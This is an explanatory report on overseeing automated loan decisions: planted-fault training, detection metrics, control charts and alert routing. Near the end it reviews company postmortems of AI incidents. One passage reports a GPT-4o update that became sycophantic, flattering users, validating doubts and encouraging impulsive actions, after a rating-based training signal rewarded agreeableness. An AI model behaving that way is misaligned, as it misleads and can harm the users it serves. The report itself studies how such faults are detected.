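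The early failure also made students trust the aid much less, but this effect wore off faster, and their trust recovered after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline in the same way. Over two hours, they looked at 97 per cent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, compared with 92 per cent among students who had seen no failure. This is encouraging for the lender, which wants officers to check the system without rejecting its sound decisions. Manzey and colleagues caution that such habits develop over months or years in real workplaces, and that a laboratory can simulate only a few hours of this.

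Checking did not always protect students, because some looked at a reading without taking it in. Of the 11 who followed the final false diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened all of them, but when the researchers stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had been, four could not recall them correctly. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow had been normal when it was much too low. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway. In an earlier experiment with 56 students, 11 of the 18 who accepted a false diagnosis had also opened every reading they needed.

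The lender can also use this method of stopping and asking. When an officer misses a planted fault in training, the trainer covers the screen and asks which documents she opened and what they showed. If she never opened the payslip, she needs a firmer routine for checking. If she opened it but remembers the wrong figure, it may help to have her type the income from the payslip before she sees the system's figure. If she saw the contradiction but assumed the system was right, her manager needs to tell her that she may overrule it.

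### Whether training can prevent automation bias

These results seem to conflict with a well-known review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). It concluded that automation bias occurs in both beginners and experts, can affect teams as well as individuals, and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". Manzey also co-authored all the experiments above.

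Much of the conflict disappears if "prevented" means stopped entirely. Practising with failures made errors less common, but two people in the experienced group still overlooked each missed alarm, and two of the 44 students who had encountered an early failure still followed the last false diagnosis. The review also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency, meaning insufficient monitoring of an automated system. This is consistent with the informed group's results, since practice with a flawless aid did not prepare them for its first missed alarm.

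The review links complacency to workload, since it occurs when other tasks compete with monitoring for attention. Training does not remove those tasks. An officer with 25 files to get through and a phone that keeps ringing may check less than she did in training, even if she remembers the lesson well.

The experiments support the claim that first-hand experience of a particular kind of failure makes people less likely to fall for that kind again, at least for a few hours, but not that it prevents them from doing so. It would be unwise to expect a single training day to keep officers alert for a year.

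### Why people miss rare faults

A further difficulty in service is that a good system's faults are rare. If 1 per cent of the lender's decisions are deviations, an officer with 25 files a day receives one about every four working days. People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target among other items. They missed 7 per cent of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and airport security officers.

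People could miss rare targets because they become worse at telling a target from a harmless item, or because they require more evidence before they report one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate these explanations in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people required far more evidence (a shift of 1.80 standardised units, where 0.8 counts as large). Their ability to tell targets from other items barely changed (0.13 units, compatible with no change). The true shift in required evidence may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

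The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people learn how rare the targets are from a long run of messages confirming that nothing was there. But feedback helped people to recognise an unreliable chatbot in the experiment by Jones and colleagues. The lender should tell officers which faults they caught or missed and which of their flags proved unfounded, but should probably not tell them they were right about each of the 24 ordinary files they let through.

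The size of the effect at the lender is unknown, because reading a loan file differs from searching an X-ray. Most of the experiments also used targets in 2 to 5 per cent of images, and very few went below 1 per cent. But the mechanism is plausible for anyone whose suspicions are nearly always unfounded, as is true of the lender's officers.

Few remedies for missing rare targets have worked. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to respond more slowly. The only one that increased the detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. It also increased false alarms.

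Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the work instead. In their first experiment, 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10 per cent of the 250 ordinary images and in all 50 extra images mixed in with them. After each extra image, a red circle showed where the T was. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary images than they did without the extra images, and false alarms stayed below 2.2 per cent. Showing the extra images in a concentrated burst halfway through worked about equally well.

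In the second experiment, the most relevant to planting faults, students had to look for both a T and an O, and for some of them every extra image contained the same letter. They became better at finding that letter but no better at finding the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested that students improved because they looked first at items resembling the letter that the extra images usually contained, not because they inspected more items. If the lender plants only misread payslips, its officers may get better at spotting them but still overlook approvals that break a hard rule.

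In these experiments, one in every four to six images was extra. No employer could plant faults at that rate in live work. Becker and colleagues also found that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from the feedback alone, so planting faults at a much lower rate may well help less.

### False threats in airport screening

Airports have planted faults in live work for many years. Threat image projection inserts an image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect. The system either adds the weapon to the picture of a passenger's bag or shows a stored picture of a complete bag that is not on the belt. A message then reveals that the threat was false if the screener responded, or shows her what she missed if she did not.

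The detailed rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (2015). The table lists them as they applied in the United Kingdom in January 2023, with a suggested equivalent for the lender.

| Rule for airports | Equivalent at the lender |
|---|---|
| The share of false images is adjustable | Start with one planted file per officer per working day |
| Screeners get no sign that an image is false until they have responded or missed it | Planted files have normal application numbers, dates and documents |
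| A message follows each hit, each miss and each alarm on a bag without a false image | The screen shows the result as soon as the officer has finished with the file |
| Screeners log in individually, and the system can store their results for at least 12 months | Results go into a log that records the officer, fault type and time |
| Screeners should not see the same complete-bag image twice within 12 months | About 220 different files a year |
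| One administrator manages the settings, and only authorised people can change them | A named person outside the team chooses and releases the files |
| False images must not impair the normal working of the equipment | An automatic stop prevents payments, letters and entries in credit registers |

How well the method works is less certain. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) examined a European airport where screeners caught 88 per cent of the false threats. But many of those threats looked fake. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34 per cent contained a visible error, such as a weapon passing through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65 per cent of images with the weapon among loose items in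 a tray, but in only 8 per cent of those with the weapon inside a bag.

Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for these flaws instead of weapons. The lender's planted files could have similar flaws, such as a payslip in an unusual typeface or a telephone number with too few digits. The lender can test for this by giving experienced officers a mixture of planted and genuine files and asking them to pick out the planted ones. If they do much better than chance, the administrator should find out how they recognised the files.

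A high catch rate on planted threats does not show that planting them improves the detection of real ones. Becker and colleagues describe training and monitoring staff as the main uses of the airport method, and say it may also improve detection directly. In breast screening, clinics can insert mammograms with known cancers as "catch trials". *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that this did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. Planted cases may therefore do little to improve detection in an organisation that already uses a second reader, although they would still show how many faults its staff miss.

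It learns that only if somebody collects the results. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2016 that American airports had not sent all their threat-projection results to the national database, even though the rules required it. Some software was incompatible, and nothing uploaded the data automatically. The missing results made it harder for the security agency to use the data to improve training.

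### Planting faults in loan files

The EDPS recommends using the airport method for automated decisions. It suggests brief tests during the work, which it calls "awareness checkpoints", such as simulated anomalies and short questions about a scenario. Planting faults in loan files requires more care than in X-ray images, because a decision on a file can trigger a payment, a letter and an entry in a credit register.

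The administrator should start with a copy of a closed application, replace the names and other identifying details, and change one thing. For example, she might divide the income field by twelve and record the system's refusal. She should never disturb the live data feed or change a real applicant's file to create the fault, because a real person could then lose a loan.

Before releasing the file, she records it in a log that the officers cannot see, along with the fault, the correct response and the time. Everyone who counts decisions has to receive the log, because two planted refusals among a day's eight applications from the small payroll company would otherwise look like the start of a real fault. The provider must also exclude planted files from any data it uses to retrain the model.

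The automatic stop has to work whether or not the officer notices the fault. If she confirms the false refusal, the file goes back to the administrator and no letter is sent. The lender should first test this in a copy of the system, and have the software withdraw any planted file still open at the end of the day. If a real fault appears, the administrator should suspend the planting until the team has dealt with it.

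Feedback works best while the file is still open. The message should show the altered field next to the original document, so that the officer can see what she might have noticed. If she has flagged an ordinary file, the message should state only that the fault was not planted, and she should treat the file as a possible real deviation. The lender can discourage her from thinking of odd files as "probably just the test" by requiring the same steps for every flag and showing the message only after she has completed them.

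Officers should know that the lender plants faults and how it will use the results, but not when or where the faults will appear. At many European airports, screeners who fall below a minimum catch rate must take remedial training and pass a test before they resume work. If the lender imposed a similar penalty based only on the catch rate, nervous officers could protect themselves by flagging anything slightly unusual.

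One planted file per officer per day adds 16 files for the team, or 80 minutes of working time at five minutes each. If four real deviations occur among the 400 genuine applications, faults rise from 1 per cent of the files to about 5 per cent (20 of 416). That is still far below the rate in Becker's experiments, so a large gain in detection would be surprising. To get closer to the laboratory conditions, the lender could add a weekly ten-minute session on old files, half of which contain a fault. Officers would know that they were practising, but the practice files would not need to enter the live workflow.

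The administrator should spread the planted files across all the system's functions and all the signs officers are supposed to recognise, including the failure patterns from their lessons. Even then, she can plant only faults that somebody has thought of, so a good result is only weak evidence of how officers would respond to an unforeseen kind of failure.

### Measuring detection

The catch rate, or hit rate, is the share of faulty files that an officer flags. It is a poor measure on its own, because an officer who flagged every file would score 100 per cent. The lender also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary files that she flags. The lender can measure this in live work by counting her unfounded flags. The few real deviations she misses are counted as ordinary files, but they hardly affect the result if they make up less than 1 per cent of the total.

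Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well a person can tell faulty files from ordinary ones, called d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50 per cent gives 0, higher proportions give positive numbers and lower ones negative numbers. For an officer who catches 80 per cent of planted faults and flags 5 per cent of ordinary files,

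d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 − (−1.64) ≈ 2.5

Someone who flagged files at random would have a d′ of 0. A second measure, the response threshold c, describes how much evidence an officer requires before she flags a file:

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The same officer has a threshold of about 0.4, which means she tends to let files pass. A negative threshold would mean she tends to flag them. The table compares her with three invented colleagues.

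| Officer | Planted faults caught | Ordinary files flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 5% | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 95% | 20% | 2.5 | −0.4 |
| Chloe | 60% | 1.2% | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| David | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |

Anna, Ben and Chloe are equally good at recognising faults and differ only in how readily they report them. Ben raises about five false alarms a day, while Chloe raises about one every three days and misses twice as many faults as Anna. A manager who looked only at the catch rate would miss this, praise Ben and send Chloe on a course. Chloe's figures are consistent with a reporting threshold that has risen because faults are rare. More planted faults might help her, or just an assurance that a few false alarms are acceptable. David catches as many faults as Anna but flags four times as many ordinary files, so he needs practice in telling faulty files from ordinary ones.

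The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is. Chloe's habits would be reasonable if a missed fault only delayed a loan by a day, but dangerous if it led a clinic to overlook a bleed.

The formula cannot be used if an officer catches every planted fault or raises no false alarms, because z has no finite value at 0 or 100 per cent. In such cases, Caruso and colleagues replaced 0 with 1/(2N) and 100 per cent with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of files on which the rate is based. An officer who catches all of 20 faults would score 97.5 per cent.

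The measure also assumes that the evidence for faulty and ordinary files follows bell curves of equal width. In tests with X-ray images, Hofer and Schwaninger found systematic departures from the theory's predictions, and recommended reporting a related measure, A′, alongside d′. The lender probably only needs to show the hit rate and false-alarm rate next to d′, so that nobody relies on a single number.

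### How many faults a test needs

At one planted file a day, each officer sees 20 in a working month. If an officer catches 16 of them (80 per cent), the 95 per cent confidence interval for her true catch rate runs from about 56 to 94 per cent. With a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent, her d′ could be anywhere from 1.8 to 3.2. So a month's results cannot show whether she is better or worse than a colleague who caught 14 or 18.

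A pass mark makes the problem worse. If officers must catch at least 75 per cent of 20 faults, someone whose true rate is 80 per cent will fail about one time in five, and someone whose true rate is 70 per cent will pass about two times in five. With 100 faults, these mistakes fall to about one in eleven and one in six, but the lender would need five months to collect that many results for each officer, and the system or the officer's skill may change in that time. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) similarly recommends that airports pool a screener's results until there are enough of them, and draw the false threats from a large and representative collection. It adds that some threats are harder to see, so two screeners shown different images may not have taken equally difficult tests.

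The team's pooled results become useful much sooner. Sixteen officers produce 320 results a month, and a catch rate of 80 per cent would have an interval of roughly 75 to 84 per cent. If the administrator uses eight types of fault equally often, there are 40 results for each type. Suppose the team catches 36 of 40 misread payslips but only 18 of 40 large applications that the system failed to refer. That difference is far too big to be chance, and the lender can use it to decide what to teach next. Monthly reports are therefore best used to find types of fault that the whole team overlooks, while individual scores are best kept for a conversation twice a year.

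### Checklists and experiments as proof

Planted faults are also relevant to testing legal compliance. The EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but it does not specify how to test this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two approaches. An auditor could use a checklist to confirm, for example, that the system has a stop button and that overseers have been made aware of automation bias. Or the organisation could run an experiment in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and researchers record whether the overseers detect and correct its errors.

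Checklists are familiar to auditors and cheap enough for a small lender. Langer and colleagues object that an organisation could satisfy one without reducing any risk. In the life-support experiment, for example, everyone in the informed group had been warned that the aid could fail, so an auditor could have ticked that item for all of them, yet 80 per cent overlooked the first missed alarm.

Experiments measure the result the law is meant to achieve, but they take time and expertise in designing studies with human participants. Results from one workplace may not hold in another, and it is unclear how often an organisation should repeat the test, for instance after an update or a change of staff. Some duties are hard to test by either approach. If people disagree about what counts as a fair decision, nobody can be certain how many unfair ones an overseer missed. Langer and colleagues propose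 combining the approaches, for example by running an experiment where a checklist gives no clear answer. Their position paper offers no data on whether the combination works.

For a lender, planted faults could supply much of the experimental evidence at a modest cost, because officers take the test during their normal work. The evidence would also be more informative than the figure organisations usually have, which is how often staff agree with the system. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95 per cent of cases. This could mean that the system was usually right or that the officers rarely questioned it. Knowing how many planted errors the officers caught would have made it easier to tell which.

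But an organisation that sets its own test can make it easy. The lender could reach a catch rate of 95 per cent by planting only negative rents and missing signatures. To prevent this, the aviation rules require the authority to check regularly that the false images are realistic and the library is up to date. No authority does this for loan files, and the EDPS is still calling for standard measures of how well people oversee automated decisions. Until such measures exist, an auditor given a catch rate should ask to see the false-alarm rate, the number of faults each figure is based on and a sample of the planted files.

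## Dividing the work between operators and automated monitoring

An officer who catches nearly every planted fault can still miss a slow change in the totals, because no single file shows it. Software can count all 400 applications every day, but it checks only what somebody has set it up to check. The lender needs both and has to decide which faults each should find.

### What automated monitors compute

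Input checks run before the model processes an application. *RAISE* (Cardoso, Moosbauer and colleagues, 2023), a framework for the safe use of AI in radiology, recommends checking that an image is of the right type and shows the right body part, that the scanner settings are within set limits, and that noise and movement are below set thresholds. The lender's software could check that an application came in on the current form, that no required field is blank and that the income is between 12,000 and 150,000. The income check would stop the nurse's application before the system refused her for earning 3,000 a year. Input checks cannot detect a wrong value that is plausible, such as the four months of trading that the system recorded for a copywriter with years of tax returns.

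Cardoso and colleagues add checks on each output. Software can flag a result with high uncertainty, test it against logical rules, or give the same case to a second, independent model and compare the answers. The second model helps only if its input data is sound. If both models use the same faulty income field, they will probably agree on the wrong decision.

A control chart tracks the decisions as a group. The lender's chart plots the share of approvals among each day's 400 applications and signals if the share falls outside the limits of 55 and 69 per cent. Statisticians call this a p chart, and *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, gives three standard errors as the conventional width. Because the chart treats each day separately, twenty consecutive days at 58 per cent would produce no signal, although chance would almost never cause such a run.

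Some organisations add rules about runs of points on the same side of the average. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, warns that these rules make false alarms much more frequent, and recommends charts that carry information over from one day to the next. The best known is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. For falling approvals, the lender would calculate

today's sum = yesterday's sum + (248 − today's approvals) − 5

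and replace any negative result with zero. The 248 is the baseline average. The 5 is an allowance of half a standard deviation (daily approvals have a standard deviation of about 9.7), which keeps small, ordinary shortfalls from piling up. The chart signals when the sum exceeds five standard deviations, or about 49 approvals. A second sum does the same for days with too many approvals.

In the following invented example, the system has begun to approve about ten applications a day fewer than before.

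| Day | Approvals | Shortfall below 248 | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 8 | 3 |
| 2 | 231 | 17 | 15 |
| 3 | 244 | 4 | 14 |
| 4 | 236 | 12 | 21 |
| 5 | 229 | 19 | 35 |
| 6 | 241 | 7 | 37 |
| 7 | 235 | 13 | 45 |
| 8 | 238 | 10 | 50 |

No day comes close to the daily chart's lower limit of 219, but the running sum passes 49 on day 8, when it reaches 50. Dividing 50 by eight days and adding back the allowance of 5 gives an estimated average shortfall of about 11, so the system is now approving roughly 237 applications a day.

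According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a daily chart takes 44 days on average to detect a shift of one standard deviation, while a cumulative-sum chart takes about ten. The cumulative-sum chart also raises fewer false alarms, one in 465 days compared with one in 370. The daily chart is slightly faster for a shift of three standard deviations (2.0 days against 2.6), so organisations often run both. After a repair, the lender can start the sum at half its alarm level instead of zero. If the repair has failed and a shift of one standard deviation remains, the chart then detects it in about six days on average instead of ten, with only slightly more false alarms.

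The cumulative-sum chart adds up harmless changes too. If approvals drop to 55 per cent before Christmas, the sum will pass its limit on about the third day unless the lender uses a seasonal baseline.

The method works for any number that the lender can calculate regularly. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of ways to detect failing medical AI, describes a study that applied it to the statistical distance between new and old sound recordings in COVID-19 data. Calculating this distance does not require knowing who was ill. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) applied the method to sensitivity, the share of cancers that a system finds, and reported few false alarms and short delays. But a clinic can calculate sensitivity only for women whose diagnosis it already knows.

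The population stability index compares two sets of proportions, and lenders have long used it to check credit scores. For each category, the software takes the actual and the expected share, and then adds up

(actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose the lender's approvals, refusals and referrals move from 62, 30 and 8 per cent to 56, 32 and 12 per cent. The three terms are then about 0.006, 0.001 and 0.016, and the index is about 0.02. By custom, analysts treat anything below 0.1 as stable and anything above 0.25 as a major change. This shift would therefore raise no alert, although the lender is approving 24 fewer people a day and referring half as many again to its staff. To reach 0.1, approvals would have to fall to about 49 per cent while referrals more than doubled to 17 per cent.

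The customary levels do not depend on the number of cases. With 400 applications a day, the index would reach 0.024 by chance only about one day in 110, so a value that high is suspicious even in a single day's figures. On weekly totals of 2,000 applications, the index would hardly ever exceed 0.01 by chance, so the lender could set its weekly alert there. For one officer's 25 files, however, the index would often exceed 0.1 by chance. The index also does not show the direction of a change, so a rise in approvals can produce the same value as a fall.

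The same formula works for inputs, such as the share of applicants in each income band. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that organisations should test separately for changes in the data and for falling performance, since either can happen without the other.

### When the outcomes come late

Only the true outcomes show directly whether decisions were right. Once the lender has them, a rise in missed payments is fairly easy to detect. Suppose 4 per cent of borrowers normally stop paying within six months, and a jump in rents raises this to 6 per cent. The lender grants about 5,000 loans a month, so chance would move the monthly figure by only about 0.3 of a percentage point, and the first affected month would stand out.

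This monitor is weak because of the delay. By the time the first month's loans are six months old, the lender has granted about 30,000 more, and roughly 600 more of those borrowers will default than would have at the old rate. The lender can shorten the wait by counting missed first payments, though many people who miss one later repay.

Regular audits give an earlier indication. Each day, an officer at the lender could decide 20 randomly chosen applications without seeing the system's decisions, which would take about 100 minutes. If officers normally disagree with the system on 10 per cent of these files, a month of 400 audits should produce about 40 disagreements. A rise to 60 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes similar audits for clinical systems when another AI model, the "judge", automatically grades their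 output. Clinicians would check a random sample, and a cumulative-sum chart would track how often they disagreed with the judge. They might find, for example, that more and more consultation notes lack follow-up instructions while the judge's scores stay the same.

Disagreement can rise because the judge, the clinical system or the mix of patients has changed, so the rise alone does not identify the cause. Steady agreement can also hide mistakes. If rents have jumped and the loan officers still apply last year's rules of thumb, they will agree with the system's decisions to lend to borrowers who can no longer afford to repay. Only the repayment data can reveal a mistake that the system and the officers share.

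Audits matter most where an operator no longer reviews each case. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers systems that would report normal images without a radiologist. Hospitals usually check quality by looking for discrepancies between readers, which is impossible if nobody reads the image. The paper suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the images the AI has passed as normal. According to the paper, waiting for incident reports would probably not be enough, since staff typically report few incidents involving medical devices.

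### Comparing detection times

If approvals slip overnight from 62 to 56 per cent, an exact binomial calculation gives a 29 per cent chance that a day's total falls to 218 or below. The daily chart therefore signals after about three and a half days on average, but about 18 per cent of the time it takes longer than a five-day working week. If real days vary more than the formula assumes and the lender uses the wider limits of 52 and 73 per cent, the average wait is about ten days.

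An officer who applied the same rule to her own 25 files would raise the alarm only if she saw eight approvals or fewer, or 23 or more. At the new rate, this happens on 1.35 per cent of days, so she would take 74 working days on average to raise it, or about three and a half months. Sixteen officers who each kept this count and shared the results would raise a first alarm after about five days, but they would also raise a false one about every 20 days when nothing was wrong.

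Now suppose that approvals are steady, but a new application form has moved foreign pensions into a field the system does not read. Two applicants a day live on such a pension, and the system refuses both because it records them as having no income. It would normally have approved 62 per cent of them, so average daily approvals fall by only about 1.2, from 248 to just under 247. The approval rate falls from 62 to 61.7 per cent.

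The daily chart would signal about as often as it does when there is no fault, and the cumulative-sum chart would take more than a year on average to detect the fault. But an officer who knows that a foreign pension counts as income can recognise the fault in the first affected file, because the pension statement contradicts the stated reason, "no verified income".

| Change | Daily chart of 400 cases | Cumulative-sum chart of 400 cases | One officer counting her 25 cases | One officer reading the file |
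|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals fall from 62% to 56% | 3.5 days | About 3 days | 74 days | Each refusal may look reasonable |
| Approvals fall by ten a day | About 44 days | About 10 days | About 185 days | Each refusal may look reasonable |
| System refuses both foreign pensioners each day | More than a year | More than a year | More than a year | First such file, if she knows the rule |

The officers can outperform the charts here without being especially vigilant. If each of them recognises the fault in only three out of ten affected files, there is still a 51 per cent chance that somebody notices on the first day and a 97 per cent chance by the end of the first week. These figures assume that the officers open the files. If they skipped every refusal under 10,000, they would never see the case of a pensioner who wanted to borrow 4,000. A random audit of 20 files would include a foreign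 pensioner only about once in ten days.

The lender has no separate chart for foreign pensioners because nobody expected to need one. Such a chart would raise suspicion within three days, because six refusals in a row would occur by chance only three times in a thousand.

### What hospitals do

Clinical AI offers the best-documented examples, although most are recent. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found that only 9 per cent of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed ten radiologists in Europe and six in the United States for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*. Most of the radiologists' AI projects were not yet in full use. The most common form of monitoring was to compare the AI's results with radiologists' reports by hand afterwards, and few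 departments used automated or statistical methods. Some vendors could not meaningfully monitor their own products or explain how a hospital should do it. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* similarly describes current practice as largely manual and reactive, and often dependent on knowing the correct diagnosis.

*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the radiology department at the Mayo Clinic in the United States monitors 17 of its own algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Software emails IT staff when a program fails or uses too much memory. When clinicians or imaging specialists find an error in an output, they file a ticket, and IT staff look for the cause. Each week the team reviews how often each algorithm ran, how often it failed and whether the input data have changed, partly with control charts. It reviews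 every algorithm in full once a year.

This arrangement follows from a distinction between two kinds of failure. In a technical failure, the program produces no output, for example because it runs out of memory. Software detects this without help. In an algorithmic failure, the program finishes normally but its output is useless, perhaps because it has outlined the wrong part of the image. Cook and colleagues report that a person has to find these failures.

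The weekly counts showed that two algorithms had stopped running. One, which maps nerve tracts in brain scans, stopped because somebody had changed the description attached to the relevant scans and the routing software no longer recognised them. The other had stopped receiving images after a change to the hospital's computer systems. The failures were obvious from a weekly count of zero, but clinicians could easily have missed them, because a clinician who gets no output for one patient may assume that nobody ordered it.

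The charts also flagged a harmless event. Staff interactions with one algorithm rose far above the usual range because a new user, who wanted the results of a different algorithm, was clicking on both. The team learned the reason only by asking the user, and then improved its training materials. Cook and colleagues describe a single large centre and do not compare its monitoring with a less intensive approach, so it is unclear how many errors the system prevents or what it would cost a smaller hospital.

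### When the metrics looked fine

AI companies have published several accounts of faults that people noticed while the automated measurements looked normal. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update, completed on 25 April 2025, to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, not only flattering users but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions.

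Before release, the model did generally well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who tried it by hand thought that its behaviour felt "slightly off". None of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable figures over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". Within two days of completing the rollout, it could see from user feedback and internal signals that the model was not behaving as intended, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

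The A/B test's measures included users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added a training signal based on the same kind of rating. OpenAI thinks this signal probably made the model more agreeable. An agreeable model tends to get good ratings, so the fault partly counted as a success in the test. The lender would make a similar mistake if it retrained its system to match officers' decisions and then judged the system by how often officers agreed with it.

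Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes faults that affected only some users of its Claude models. On 5 August, a routing error began sending about 0.8 per cent of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. Two more faults followed on 25 and 26 August. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the routing error much more common. It affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

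At first the error affected only a small share of cases, similar to the lender's two foreign pensioners among 400, so an average over all requests would hardly have changed. Individual users could be affected much more, because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same wrong server. Anthropic says its tests missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. One of the later faults sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, which any reader would recognise as wrong.

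But the users' reports did not lead to a quick diagnosis. The reports began in early August, and Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August and corrected the routing on 4 September. Some users saw serious problems while others saw none, so the reports seemed to contradict each other. The company also had no clear way to connect the reports with its recent changes, and its privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

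Much the same happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, a programming assistant. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. In March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. Later that month, it released an update meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. The update instead cleared it at every step, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. In April, an instruction to write shorter answers reduced the quality of its code. At first, neither internal use nor the company's tests reproduced the problems. The faulty update had passed human and automated code review as well as several kinds of software test. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, partly because the fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle and two unrelated experiments hid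 it.

The instruction about shorter answers had shown no sign of harm in several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic later removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3 per cent drop. Automated monitoring could have found this fault before users did, but only if it had included a test that could detect it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives a lighter example of a person's observation leading to a measurement. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and the company investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included in the investigation. The company found that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the release, but was not alarmed until a later model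 used such words even more.

It then broke down the count by the personality users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of all responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This breakdown led OpenAI to a training signal that had favoured metaphors with creatures in them. No existing test had flagged the habit, but once someone had identified it, software could count it across all of ChatGPT's traffic and show where it was concentrated.

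All four accounts come from the companies, and all describe complaints that turned out to be justified. They don't show how often testers felt uneasy about a model that was fine, so they can't establish how much weight a vague impression deserves. OpenAI has nevertheless committed to blocking releases on qualitative signals even when its A/B tests look good. An easier first step for the lender would be to measure something new when several officers report similar concerns. If three officers think the system has become "harsh on older people", an analyst can compare refusals by age group the same afternoon.

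### Who should receive which alert

An alert is useful only to someone who can act on it. Gaube and colleagues suggest that developers check a system's technical functions against benchmarks while experts in the field evaluate its outputs. A loan officer can't fix a stopped data feed, but she needs to know which figures it has made unreliable. The lender might divide its alerts as follows.

| Alert | Who receives it | What the loan officers see |
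|---|---|---|
| Data feed late or stopped | IT support | One notice naming the affected field |
| Value outside the input conditions | Officer who has the file | A note beside the value |
| Broken hard rule | Officer who has the file, and the team leader | The decision on hold, with the rule |
| Daily rate outside its limits | Team leader | Nothing, unless she wants them to look for something |
| Cumulative sum or stability index above its limit | Owner of the expected range | Nothing until the owner has a likely cause |
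| Repayments worse than expected | Analyst with the repayment data | New guidance on the affected applicants |

Telling officers that "approvals are below the limit today" could do harm. They cannot tell which of their 25 files caused the low rate, and some may start overturning correct refusals to raise it. A notice such as "The new form may lose foreign pensions, so compare the pension statement with the income field" gives them something to check.

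*Human Oversight*, a guide to the technical side of the EU's AI Act, holds that software should mainly collect metrics and supporting information, while interpretation, decisions and intervention must remain with people. This is a sensible default for an unexplained fall in approvals, but it is too strict for hard rules. If an applicant's income has not been verified, software can hold back the approval until an officer has looked at it, which is safer than relying on her to notice the omission.

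### Too many alerts

A monitor that runs many checks on every file can produce many false alerts even if each check is rarely wrong. Suppose the lender checks 40 fields in each application and each check wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of sound values. With 400 applications a day, the monitor would produce 80 false alerts, or five for each officer, and 18 per cent of the files would carry at least one. An officer who learns that the alerts are nearly always false will stop reading them, including the one about the nurse's income. Reducing the error rate to 0.05 per cent would leave eight false alerts a day for the whole team.

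A single fault can also set off many alerts. If the feed from a payroll company stops, the software may report blank fields, a late delivery, a jump in referrals and three subgroups outside their limits. The software should combine alerts that share a supplier and a time into one message, because the team leader may otherwise spend the morning closing duplicates.

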